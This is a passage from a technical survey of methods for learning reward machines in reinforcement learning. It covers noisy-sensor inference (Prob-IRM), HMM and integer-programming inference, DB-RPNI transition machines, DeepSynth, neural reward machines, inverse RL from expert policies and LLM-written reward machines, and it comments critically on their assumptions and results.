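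The noise was milder than the paper's "20% error rate" suggests. Parac and colleagues set the sensors so that a detection was correct with probability 0.9 or 0.8. With a prior of 2/108, a sensor reaches 0.8 if its sensitivity and specificity are both about 99.5 per cent, which means about two false alarms in 500 steps. The sensor in the worked example, whose detections are correct only 65 per cent of the time, is noisier than any in the main tests.

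The comparison with recurrent PPO doesn't show much about noise, because recurrent PPO also failed in all three OfficeWorld tasks when the sensors were perfect. Its main difficulty was probably learning from rare rewards. It received the same sensor probabilities as Prob-IRM but no shaping rewards, and its LSTM had only 32 units, the largest size the researchers tried. ISA is the better comparison for noise, since it did well without noise in five of the six tasks.

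Prob-IRM differs from ISA both in how it learns the machine and in how it uses it. One test by Parac and colleagues helps separate the effects of these differences. They replaced the beliefs with a cut-off, so that Prob-IRM treated an event as certain if its probability exceeded 0.7. With sensors at 0.8, the agent still did well on the coffee task, so leaving some examples unexplained may have mattered more there than keeping a belief. But using beliefs avoids the need to choose a cut-off, and with a cut-off of 0.9, Prob-IRM rejected every detection and the agent learned nothing.

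In a harder test, where all three relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine allows the agent to get coffee and reach the office in the same step, so at every step there was a small probability that both had happened. These probabilities added up until the belief in a final state reached one half, the threshold at which the program ends an episode, so the episode ended early. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly.

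Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine led to an optimal policy with these detectors, though Prob-IRM was only slightly worse than the handwritten machine. This is probably the most realistic test in the paper, and it suggests that a correct machine is not enough to produce an optimal policy when the detectors are poor.

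Agents also struggled with longer tasks. With sensors at 0.8, they learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each required event appears in a sampled copy with probability 0.8, all three events appear in 51 per cent of copies, and all five in 33 per cent. False alarms spoil some of the copies that contain every required event. The search also became slower. ILASP took less than 1 per cent of the running time in the coffee task, but 27 per cent on average, and up to 75 per cent, in the noisiest version of the A-to-D task.

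### What Prob-IRM assumes

Because Prob-IRM updates beliefs the same way as IBU, it has the same problem with repeated readings. Parac and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks into a wall and stays on a square where the coffee sensor keeps firing. The belief in u₁ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. If the sensor is repeating one error, such as confusing some object with a coffee machine, the belief should stay at 0.65.

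The update is also wrong if the sensor's errors are independent from one step to the next. Suppose the sensor fires once and then stays silent twice on the same square. Since a coffee machine doesn't move, the three readings give a probability of about 0.02 per cent that there is coffee on that square. But Prob-IRM's belief in u₁ stays at 0.65, because a silent reading never moves the machine back to u₀. Parac and colleagues report that repeated readings had little practical effect in their experiments. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* avoids this problem by combining the readings from each environment state, but that is difficult when the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state.

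Prob-IRM also assumes that different events are independent, given their own sensor readings. Suppose a camera image shows either coffee or mail, but the detector can't distinguish them and gives each a probability of one half. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25 per cent chance of both and the same chance of neither. Half of the sampled labels would be impossible, and the quarter containing both events would advance the task by two stages at once. Fog or poor lighting could also violate the assumption by affecting many detectors together.

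The agent must also know for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable if a person supervises the agent. This certainty makes learning much easier, because every sampled copy has the correct outcome even if its events are wrong. In principle, the penalties could also compensate for a few wrong outcomes, but Parac and colleagues didn't test this. SRMI tolerates noisy rewards but needs correct labels, so neither method handles the case where the agent's sensors and reward are both not fully reliable.

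Allowing unexplained examples also removes ISA's guarantee that learning will stop after finitely many new machines. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B, but the penalty for adding a second transition is larger than the penalty for ignoring the rarer kind of success. The learner can then alternate forever between a machine for A and one for B. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because each switch needs more new episodes than the last, and the hundredth would come after more than two billion episodes.

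A more important limitation for partially observable environments is that Prob-IRM, like ISA, learns only what it needs to explain how episodes end. For instance, if the agent can reach the office only after getting coffee, the learned machine may leave out coffee.

LRM does search for memory beyond what the outcomes alone require, but noisy labels would undermine its objective. If every sensor can give a false alarm or miss an event, any label can follow any other, however rarely. With enough data, every set N(u, ℓ) would contain every label, and all machines would get the same score. A version of LRM for noisy sensors would have to compare how often labels follow one another, as the state-merging methods do.

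## 2023 to 2025: faster inference, and a second machine for hidden transitions

Finding a machine that fits a set of traces can take hours, even with reliable labels. Between 2022 and 2025, three groups tried alternatives to the SAT solvers and local searches used in earlier work. Two of the methods assume that the agent sees the full environment state, so that only its progress through the task is hidden. The third drops this assumption but requires a deterministic environment.

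### Learning the task as a hidden Markov model

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) covers tasks that give a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. In one example, an agent in a house has to fetch coffee, serve it to a guest on the couch, turn on the TV and go upstairs. It sees its square, the label and the reward, but not the state of the automaton that tracks the task.

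A hidden Markov model describes this situation using a hidden state that changes at random from step to step and produces an observation at each step. Here the hidden state is a pair of a square and an automaton state, and the observation is the square and the reward. The user has to guess an upper limit on the number of automaton states, but guessing too high only produces duplicate states.

The method has three steps:

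1. **Estimate the transition probabilities.** The Baum-Welch algorithm starts from a guess. It uses the guess to work out how probable each hidden state was at each step of the recorded episodes, re-estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and repeats this until they stop changing. A poor first guess makes this slow, so Abate and colleagues first learn how the agent moves between squares. They then make one copy of these movements for each automaton state and add a small probability of moving between copies.
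2. **Extract the automaton.** Suppose the agent can step from one square onto either of two empty squares. Both steps have the same label, so they must lead to the same automaton state, and the method merges the two results. It continues until there is nothing left to merge.
3. **Remove labels that don't matter.** If the agent can reach the stairs only by crossing a carpet, the first two steps may make the carpet part of the task. The method assumes that a label has no effect, merges the states it connects, and checks whether the smaller automaton still classifies every episode correctly.

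Almost all the time goes into the first step. It took 26.3 seconds on a 3×3 grid with a three-state automaton, and about 19 hours on a 5×5 grid with a five-state automaton (125 hidden states). A SAT-based program failed to learn a five-state automaton on the 3×3 grid within 150,000 seconds, while Baum-Welch took 5,233 seconds.

### Integer programming without labels

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, use no labels. They look for reward conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state earn different rewards on different occasions. In the coffee task, stepping into the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0.

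An integer program then assigns a machine state to every point in the traces so that the conflicts disappear. For each step and each pair of machine states i and j, a variable is 1 if the machine moves from i to j at that step, and 0 otherwise. The constraints are:

- Every trace starts in the initial machine state, and each step begins in the machine state where the previous one ended.
- From a given machine state, the same state, action and next state always lead to the same new machine state.
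- If the old and new machine states are also the same, the reward must be the same.

The solver starts with two machine states and adds another whenever the constraints have no solution. Among the solutions, it picks one with the fewest "hidden triggers", the environment steps that change the machine state. In the coffee task, these are steps onto a coffee machine.

To save time, Hyde and Santos don't let the machine return to a state it has left. If the agent had to repeat a patrol indefinitely, the machine would therefore need new states for every round.

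The agent stores only the traces that contradict its current machine, as in JIRP. The agent learned optimal behaviour in all four OfficeWorld tasks. The coffee task took about 4 stored traces and 0.1 seconds of solving, but the A-to-D task took 44 traces and 12,000 seconds.

Rewarding each stage of a task made the search much faster. In a task where the agent had to cook, eat and leave, solving took an average of 4.4 seconds with a reward at each stage and 1,103 seconds with the total reward given only at the end. An early reward shows which histories differ, and this helps explain differences in later rewards.

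In the cookie domain, however, the agent would keep the naive machine and gain no memory, because this method uses only conflicts between rewards.

### The missing key

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small building. A corridor leads to an orange room with a key, a locked cyan room with a toilet, and a green room with a sofa. The agent sees only which area it is in. To earn a reward of 1, it has to get the key, visit the toilet, and then sit on the sofa. If it sits down too early, the episode ends without a reward.

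The smallest reward machine has two states, for before and after the agent visits the toilet. It predicts every reward correctly without tracking the key, because the key affects the reward only by letting the agent reach the toilet. But in the corridor, the agent needs to know whether it has the key, since going up leads to the cyan room if it does and otherwise leaves it where it is.

Wu and colleagues add a transition machine, which predicts the next observation instead of the reward. It has states Q, an initial state q₀ and two functions:

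- δ_Q : Q × 2ᴾ → Q gives the next machine state from the current one and the label.
- δ_P : Q × O × A → O gives the next observation from the machine state, the current observation and the action.

Their reward machine has the same form but outputs a number. The agent runs both machines and chooses its action from the observation and the two machine states:

| What the agent has done | Reward machine | Transition machine | Going up from the corridor | Sitting on the sofa |
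|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet found the key | u₀ | q₀ | Stays in the corridor | No reward |
| Found the key | u₀ | q₁ | Enters the cyan room | No reward |
| Found the key and visited the toilet | u₁ | q₁ | Enters the cyan room | Reward of 1 |

If both machines always predict correctly, the pair of machine states meets the 2019 definition of a perfect reward machine. With two separate machines, the learner can look for the smallest of each, so it doesn't need a special objective like LRM's.

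The transition machine also simplifies the reward machine. Suppose the agent got its reward just for entering the cyan room. Going up from the corridor would then earn 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the reward machine would have to track the key too. Wu and colleagues avoid this by learning the transition machine first and adding its state to each observation. The reward machine then needs only one state.

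### Merging a small tree

The learning algorithm, DB-RPNI, is a version of RPNI, the state-merging method Xu and colleagues used in their experiments. It runs once for each machine. Only labels can change the machine state, while each observation-action pair has an output, which is the next observation or the reward.

Before merging anything, the method removes labels the user knows never matter, such as the empty label in the corridor. It also removes pairs whose output never changes in the data. For the transition machine in this example, the only pair left is going up from the corridor.

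Suppose three short episodes produce this tree, with one node for each sequence of labels:

| Labels so far | Result of going up from the corridor |
|---|---|
| None (the root) | Stays in the corridor |
| sofa | Stays in the corridor |
| sofa, key | Enters the cyan room |
| sofa, key, toilet | Enters the cyan room |
| key | Enters the cyan room |
| key, sofa | Enters the cyan room |

The algorithm works outward from the root:

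1. It accepts the root as the first machine state and compares it with the node "sofa". They have the same result, so they are compatible.
2. Merging them forces another merge. The label "key" may lead from the combined node to only one place, so "key" and "sofa, key" must become one node as well. Their results agree, so both merges go ahead.
3. The combined "key" node has a different result from the root. There is no other accepted state to merge it with, so the algorithm promotes it to a second machine state.
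4. The remaining nodes, "key, sofa" and "sofa, key, toilet", conflict with the root but agree with the second state, so they merge with it.

The result is the two-state transition machine from the previous table. The forced merges also help catch mistakes. If the agent had never tried the door before its first visit to another room, the root would have no result to compare, and "key" might seem compatible with the root. But merging them would force "sofa" and "key, sofa" together, which have different results, so the algorithm would reject the merge.

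### What the data must contain

Wu and colleagues prove that DB-RPNI finds the smallest correct machine if the data meet three conditions, which they call structure completeness:

- The traces visit every state of the true machine.
- They use every transition between its states.
- Whenever two label sequences in the data lead to different states, the data show different outputs for the same observation and action after those sequences.

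The small tree fails the second condition because the agent never returns to the key room, so the learned machine has no transition for a second "key". The third condition is very demanding, since an episode that ends just after the agent gets the key violates it unless another episode with the same labels goes on to try the door. Wu and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that in practice the data only have to prevent wrong merges.

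With complete data, the stated running time is of order |U|·|L|·T·F, where |U| is the number of machine states, |L| the number of labels, T the number of nodes in the tree and F the largest number of outputs recorded at a node. Without complete data, the bound is T³·F. For seven states, five labels and a tree of 100,000 nodes, the two bounds are 3.5 million times F and 10¹⁵ times F. The smaller bound seems slightly too low because its proof allows only one attempted merge for each machine state and label. A node may conflict with several accepted states before it matches one, which could add another factor of |U|.

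### How much faster it was

Wu and colleagues compared DB-RPNI with the two earlier methods on traces from a randomly acting agent. The tasks had three, four and five phases:

| Grid | Traces | Average length | DB-RPNI | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 275 | 26.7 steps | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4×4 | 500 | 124.4 steps | 3.9 s | Over 6,000 s | About 5,500 s |
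| 5×5 | 6,000 | 257.6 steps | 56.1 s | Timed out | Timed out |

On the 4×4 grid, DB-RPNI was over a thousand times faster than either of the other two methods. The programming language doesn't explain the difference, because DB-RPNI was written in Python and the core of the hidden Markov method in C++.

But the methods solve different problems. The hidden Markov method also estimates how the environment behaves, and Hyde and Santos's method works without the labels that DB-RPNI receives. Large fixed data sets also put the competing methods at a disadvantage. Hyde and Santos's method normally stores only a few dozen contradictory traces, whereas the 4×4 data contain about 62,000 steps. With four machine states, each step needs up to 16 variables, for a total of up to about a million.

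The hidden Markov method can also finish on a 5×5 grid. Abate and colleagues completed a run in 19 hours, but they used at most 280,000 steps, compared with 1.5 million here. Even compared with their 19 hours, 56 seconds is about 1,200 times faster.

Abate and colleagues had tried three standard RPNI programs on their own data, but two returned wrong automata and one crashed. DB-RPNI probably did better because it can compare an output for every observation and action at a node, while a standard learner of task automata has only a record of which sequences completed the task.

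### A larger grid

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues generated a 25×25 grid with five labelled positions. A transition machine with seven states determined which of these positions the agent could enter, and a reward machine with three states determined the rewards. They then removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed:

| Version | States with 1,000 traces (transition, reward) | Time | States with 10,000 traces (transition, reward) | Time |
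|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7, 2 | 412 s | 7, 2 | 4,175 s |
| Without adding the transition state to observations | 7, 218 | 26,977 s | 7, 15 | 4,253 s |
| Keeping pairs with constant outputs | 7, 2 | 3,176 s | 7, 2 | 30,396 s |
| Keeping labels that never matter | Over 250, – | Over 172,800 s | 8, 2 | 65,728 s |
| Keeping both | – | – | – | Over 172,800 s |

The paper's text gives three states for the full method's reward machine, but its table gives two. Two could be correct, because one of the original machine's three states ends the episode. The agent never acts in that state, so the data contain no outputs that would distinguish it from the others.

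Adding the transition machine's state to the observations mattered most when data were scarce, and without it the reward machine grew to 218 states. Removing irrelevant labels was even more important, and with 1,000 traces the method failed without this step. The user must know in advance which labels to ignore.

Wu and colleagues report that a Q-learning agent that used the seven-state and two-state machines as memory reached an optimal policy in this grid. They didn't compare it with an agent that had a different kind of memory.

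### The cost of excluding chance

DB-RPNI treats a single disagreement as proof that two nodes differ, which is valid only if the environment is deterministic. In the cookie domain, an agent can press the button, go to the green room and find a cookie in one episode but not in another. The labels before the agent enters the room are the same in both episodes, so both results belong to the same node. No transition machine can predict both, and the published pseudocode overwrites the earlier result with the later one.

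Moves that sometimes fail cause more widespread errors. Suppose two nodes should merge and have outputs for the same 20 pairs of observation and action. If each move has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and always fails in the same way, the probability that all 20 outputs match is about 14 per cent. The algorithm would therefore usually keep the nodes separate and create a state that the agent doesn't need.

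DB-RPNI can't replace LRM in the domains LRM was designed for, which have failed moves and randomly placed cookies. LRM could run on Wu and colleagues' grids, but they didn't include it in their experiments, so their results don't show which method is faster or finds better machines on deterministic problems.

Their results might differ in the building with the locked room. A machine that records the key would score better under LRM's objective. Without the key, only {key} and {sofa} can follow the corridor's empty label, and {toilet} becomes possible once the agent has the key. Recording the key therefore lowers the objective's term for leaving the corridor without it from log 3 to log 2.

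However, visiting the toilet doesn't change which labels can come next, so recording the visit doesn't improve LRM's objective. A designer could fix this by adding an event for sitting on the sofa successfully. With separate machines for rewards and observations, the learner finds both facts without the extra event.

### Extensions to random environments in 2026

Wu and colleagues suggest using probabilistic automata to handle randomness. The merging procedure would need little change. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a software library in which a programmer mainly has to specify when two nodes are compatible. A version for random environments could compare how often each next observation occurs, as the statistical methods with sample bounds do. However, it would need many examples where DB-RPNI needs one.

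*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a test for a different purpose. It trains a recurrent network to act, then merges histories after which the network chooses actions with similar frequencies. This produces a finite-state copy of the network's policy, and the method works in random environments. But the copy contains only the memory the network has learned to use, so it can't keep track of a key that the network ignores.

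*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a transition machine for random environments. Its method, TCIRL, learns an automaton for a hidden change in how the environment behaves. In the main example, an agent treats a patient on a 5×5 grid with four gene sites. At first, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 at each step. Once the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, possibly with other visits in between, the symptoms instead improve with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent sees the symptoms but not which phase the patient is in.

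TCIRL avoids estimating frequencies by using markers, which are events that can happen in only one phase. For example, if the symptoms get worse, the change hasn't happened yet, but if they improve without medicine, it has. When a marker contradicts the current automaton, a SAT solver searches for a new automaton, as in JIRP. Some steps have no marker, so the exact moment of the change may remain uncertain in any one episode.

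The agent learned the correct sequence and did as well as one that knew it from the start. Ordinary Q-learning remained in the first phase in 58 per cent of test episodes. But someone has to supply the markers, and the agent must see everything except the phase. The change also can happen only once and can't be undone, so the method doesn't fit the cookie domain, where cookies come and go.

Collecting suitable data is also harder when outcomes are random. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows that an agent can visit every state of the true automaton and still never learn that it needs memory. Its example compares two models in which the agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run to the end of a corridor. Waiting produces a random observation in both models, while running shows the cue again in one and a random observation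 in the other. If the agent always waits, both models predict its data equally well, however much it collects.

Their algorithm takes two candidate models and the actions an agent uses, and checks whether those actions could ever lead the models to different predictions by following both models side by side through every pair of states the agent can reach. If the agent may also run, the algorithm finds that running after a cue is the experiment that separates the models. It checked about a million pairs of states in 4.65 seconds. The algorithm can identify an experiment for a learner to try, but it can't find the automaton by itself because someone must first propose the two models.

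## 2019 to 2026: machines learned without given events or rewards

Almost every method so far needs someone to supply event detectors, and most also need the agent's rewards. Several groups have tried to remove one or both requirements by taking events from the objects in an image, training an event detector on rewards, inferring the task from an expert's behaviour, or having language models write the reward machine.

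### Events from the objects on a screen

In *DeepSynth*, Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019) worked on the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, climb down a second ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key. The player earns 100 points for taking the key and another 300 for opening a door, but none before taking the key. The original deep Q-network (DQN) never scored in this game.

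DeepSynth relies on an existing image-segmentation program to divide each frame into objects. An event is true when the character's pixels overlap with another object's, so the label is {rope} while the character is on the rope. The names don't matter, and the rope could just as well be "object 3". The method then repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays and records the sequence of labels.
2. A SAT solver finds the smallest automaton that accepts what the agent recorded. To save time, the method cuts the record into overlapping windows of three labels and keeps one copy of each. An automaton fitted only to things that did happen tends to accept too much, so the method also rules out any pair of successive labels that never occurred.
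3. The agent trains a separate network for each automaton state. It gets a bonus whenever it reaches an object for the first time since it last lost a life. If it finds a new object, the solver builds a new automaton.

Unlike ISA, DeepSynth can learn an automaton for the route to the key before the agent has touched the key, because it fits the automaton to labels instead of rewards.

The agent learned to take the key and open a door, and found a shortcut that skips the first ladder. A hierarchical version of DQN found the door only after 2 million steps, and two other agents needed 100 million and 200 million. Earlier methods for learning reward machines, including LRM and JIRP, scored nothing. But DeepSynth without its bonus also scored nothing, so the automaton alone was not enough. The comparison doesn't include an agent with the same bonus and no automaton, so it doesn't show how much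 the automaton added.

DeepSynth learned a successful policy for each of 22 smaller tasks, in 10 to 450 episodes. DQN failed only on the ten tasks whose automata need four or more states, as we would expect of an agent that can't remember its progress.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also argue that the bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged because it is a form of reward shaping. Their proof seems to have a gap. Under the shaping rule, an agent that gains potential on entering a state loses it on leaving, whereas DeepSynth's agent keeps every bonus. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a goal gives a reward of 1 on the tenth step, worth 0.387 at the start. A two-step detour lowers this to 0.314. If the detour passes a new object on the first step and the bonus is 0.1, it becomes the better choice. This may matter little in practice, since Hasanbeig and colleagues keep the bonus much smaller than the game's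 own rewards.

DeepSynth still needs a segmentation program that picks out the right objects. It also depends on a human-chosen rule that touching an object is what counts as an event.

### Training a detector through a known machine

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) consider an agent that knows the reward machine but not what its events look like. In their example, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door, in any order, on a grid that also contains a gem. The machine has eight states, one for each combination of required places already visited. At each step the agent sees a picture of the grid, but it isn't told what the pickaxe, lava or door looks like.

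A neural network takes the picture and assigns a probability to each of five events (the four items and an empty square). The method turns these probabilities into a belief about the machine state, using the same formula as IBU, and from that belief it computes a probability for each possible reward. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the rewards the agent received.

Suppose that on the agent's first step, the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the pickaxe and 0.5 to an empty square. The belief that the agent has visited one required place is then 0.5. If the reward shows that it has, the error is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The whole calculation consists of sums and products, so the program can compute how each weight in the network contributed to the error and adjust that weight. The next time the network receives a similar picture, it will assign more probability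 to an event that explains the reward.

This requires informative rewards. If the agent got a reward only for finishing the task, the network would learn nothing from failed episodes. It would learn from a success only that the last square held one of the three required items, but not which one or what the agent had visited earlier. Umili and colleagues therefore used shaped rewards that depend on how many steps of the machine remain.

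### Why several labellings fit the same rewards

Even with shaped rewards, the network can't learn which item is which. In the example, the rewards depend only on how many of the three required places the agent has visited, so a network that swaps the names "lava" and "door" still predicts every reward correctly. There are six ways to assign the three names. The gem and the empty square don't affect the task, so the network can label each of them either "gem" or "empty", which gives four combinations for each of the six assignments. In total, 24 labellings fit perfectly, and more data from the same task can't reduce this number.

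Other tasks on the same map can:

| Tasks the agent has learned from | Labellings that fit all the rewards |
|---|---|
| Visit the pickaxe, lava and door in any order | 24 |
| The same, and visit the three in a fixed order | 4 |
| Both of these, and visit the gem | 1 |

Umili and colleagues wrote a program that finds all such labellings for a given machine. It tests candidate labellings on short sequences of events, discards each one as soon as it produces a wrong reward, and tests only the rest on longer sequences. With five events there are 3,125 possible labellings. An average of 27.3 fitted the tasks that only required visits, and 6 fitted the tasks that also had something to avoid. The program took less than a second per task, while checking every labelling in full took about 400 seconds.

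Such a wrong labelling does no harm to an agent that performs only the original task, because the resulting machine states are renamed copies of the right ones and work equally well as memory. It becomes a problem when a person reads the machine to learn what the agent has done, or when someone reuses the detector for a new task such as "avoid the lava". *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes how to train the detector on many temporal-logic tasks, which also helps with sparse rewards.

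In the 2024 experiments, the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64-by-64-pixel image. It earned almost as much reward as an agent with perfect detectors, especially when it saw coordinates. A recurrent network did much worse and often settled on a poor policy. However, the recurrent agent learned only from the rewards, while the other two also had the reward machine.

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) give the two agents more equal information by learning the machine as well. The transitions start as adjustable probabilities, and a "temperature" setting pushes each one towards 0 or 1 so that the result resembles an ordinary automaton. The same rewards train the detector and the machine together.

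Over five runs per task, this agent generally earned more than the recurrent one, most clearly when the task included something to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalty for touching a forbidden item, which shows exactly which observation mattered. A machine with 30 states did about as well as one with 5, so the user needn't know the right number of states. But Dewidar and Umili gave the method the true number of events, which they call unrealistic. They also measured the method by the rewards it earned, and an agent can earn high rewards with a machine that is hard to interpret.

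### Inferring the task from an expert's behaviour

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) use labels but no rewards. They infer a machine by watching an expert that already performs the task.

"Partially observed" refers to what the observer sees of the expert's policy. The expert sees the full environment state and knows its machine state, so it isn't acting in a POMDP. The observer sees the environment state, the labels so far and the probability of each of the expert's actions, but not the rewards or the machine state. If σ is the sequence of labels so far and u(σ) is the machine state after reading it, the observer knows

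π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u(σ))

for all sequences up to some length, without knowing u.

The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it takes every action some of the time and every possible history eventually occurs. It is more likely to take the actions it prefers.

In the main example, the expert patrols four rooms, A to D, in order on a grid of 16 squares. On a square in room B, the expert tends to head for C if it has come from A, but if it started in B, it still has to go to A. Because it acts differently on the same square after the sequences AB and B, these sequences must lead to different machine states.

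The method collects all such pairs and passes them to a SAT solver, which tries the smallest machines first, as in JIRP. With four states and four labels, there are 64 variables, one for each possible transition. The constraints require each state and label to lead to exactly one next state, and the two sequences in each pair to end in different states. An inverse reinforcement learning method then looks for rewards that would make the expert's policy optimal.

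Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if the expert would behave identically under both. They prove that their method finds the true machine up to this equivalence if the observer knows the policy for sequences of length

|S| · n²

where |S| is the number of environment states and n is a limit on the number of machine states. The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. Together with the environment state, they can be in at most |S| · n² combinations. Any longer history must visit some combination twice, and the part between the two visits can be cut out without changing where the history ends. So if a long pair of histories shows that the candidate is wrong, a short pair does too.

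The experiments needed much shorter sequences. The guaranteed lengths below assume that the observer knows the true number of machine states:

| Task | Environment states | Length used | Guaranteed length | Pairs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
| Patrol four rooms joined by a hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |
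| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding a third | 60 | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | 0.5 s |

In the first three tasks, every solution was the true machine with its states renamed. The hallway required longer sequences because the expert passes through it between rooms. All four rows use LRM's rule against drifting, which lets the observer ignore repeated labels. Without this rule, the first task produced 168,341 pairs and took 7 seconds to solve.

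The last task shows how different two policy-equivalent machines can be. If the expert builds the two arrangements correctly, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the bad arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. Over a thousand four-state machines fitted this behaviour. The smallest machine that fitted it had three states and used the same state for lasting success and permanent failure. That machine predicts the expert's behaviour, but a person can't tell from its states whether the task went well.

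The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, adds tests on a robot arm with continuous states and on data from experiments with mice.

### Dropping the labels as well

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, by the same three researchers, drops the labels too. The observer sees only which squares the expert visited and how it acts, so the SAT solver must determine both which squares share a label and how labels change the machine state. The guaranteed length is still |S| · n², but the observer can recover the labels only up to renaming. For the four-room patrol, there are six ways to name the machine states and six ways to name the labels, so at best 36 equivalent solutions remain.

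The observer found exactly these 36 from sequences of up to nine squares, and it grouped the squares into the right rooms. But dropping the labels made the problem much larger. The 382,000 sequences and about 414 million pairs took up nearly 25 gigabytes, and the solver could use only a random sample of them.

Most of these pairs add no information, so the researchers let the observer begin with short sequences and then choose which longer ones to ask about. It looks for two routes to the same square that about half of the remaining candidates predict will end in the same machine state. It then asks how the expert would act after each route. If the actions differ, all the candidates that predicted the same state are wrong. If the actions match, the observer learns nothing, because different machine states can call for the same action.

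In the patrol task, sequences of up to six squares left 1,152 candidates. In the ideal case, five informative answers would each halve this number, leaving 36. The observer asked about 250 pairs at each further length, chosen by comparing 200 of the candidates. By length 13, it had reached the right 36 in 96.6 per cent of 30 trials. When it chose pairs at random instead, an average of 378 candidates remained. The chosen pairs took up 0.15 gigabytes, and the whole process took about an hour instead of two.

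The second task was to carry goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The observer started with more than 150,000 candidates. It compared 100 at a time and found the right machine and labels in all 15 trials by length 12, while random questions had made no useful progress by length 20.

To answer these questions, someone must know exactly how the expert would act after any route the observer picks, including routes the expert would rarely take. The observer also needs a complete model of the environment, which must have finitely many states. The paper presents the method as a foundation, not yet a practical tool. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) use more realistic data. They learn the machine and its events together from visual demonstrations of robot tasks, without a list of events or any rewards.

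### Machines written by language models

A language model can use general knowledge that these methods lack, such as the fact that keys open doors. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give a model a natural-language description of the task and an image of the environment. The model writes the reward machine, a Python function to detect each event, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". For a fixed number of rounds, a second model criticises the result and the first revises it. A person can also approve the machine or ask for changes.

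The agent then learns with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the sum of the machine's rewards and the environment's. Its policy receives the current instruction as a vector of numbers, and similar instructions have similar vectors. An agent that has learned to pick up a blue key in one task can therefore reuse this skill in another task whose machine has a similar instruction. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without further training, using a new machine that combined familiar steps.

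GPT-4o wrote the machines for the main experiments, which had three runs each:

- In three hard grid worlds with keys, locked doors and obstacles, agents with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward. Plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself made no progress.
- In a 3D world like Minecraft, the agent consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond. The same learning method without the machine made little progress.
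- On simulated robot-arm tasks, the machines raised the success rate in most cases.

The baselines had no reward machine, so these results show that the generated machines are useful but not how they compare with handwritten ones. In another experiment, open models of various sizes wrote machines for 1,000 tasks, and larger models produced syntactically correct ones far more reliably. Another language model judged the machines, and it came from the Qwen family, as did some of the models being tested.

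Neither kind of check would reliably catch a machine that specifies a slightly wrong task. For example, a generated machine could fail to check for decorations on the office square, as the 2018 coffee machine did. It would still be syntactically correct, and an agent would learn well with it in OfficeWorld. Creus Castanver and colleagues also guarantee that the added rewards preserve the best policy for the original task, but only if the machine is well designed, which someone still has to establish. They find the machines easy for people to read and change, which makes human review more practical. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but their machines would still need checking.

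### Would these methods remember a hidden cookie?

The experiments in this section mainly test whether a machine can track progress through a task, not whether it can store information about a hidden part of the environment. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge fits on one screen, Umili and colleagues' pictures show the whole grid, and Shehab and colleagues' expert sees the full state. An agent in a Minecraft-like world probably sees only its surroundings, but Creus Castanver and colleagues treat the environment as an MDP and don't test whether the machine helps the agent remember things out of view. The closest test is Li and colleagues' Traffic Light experiment, in which the agent had only a forward-facing camera and GPT-4o detected events, but people had written the machine.

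In the cookie domain, a neural reward machine trained on rewards would not need to record where the cookie is, since the naive machine already explains every reward. DeepSynth learns from labels, which do contain evidence of the cookie's location, but it would not detect that evidence with the settings used for Montezuma's Revenge. With those settings, it rules out only impossible pairs of labels. In the cookie domain, an agent that has pressed the button and found the blue room empty can't find the green room empty too. The shortest impossible sequence of this type has five labels: button, hallway, empty blue room, hallway, empty green room. DeepSynth could check longer sequences, but the search would take more time.

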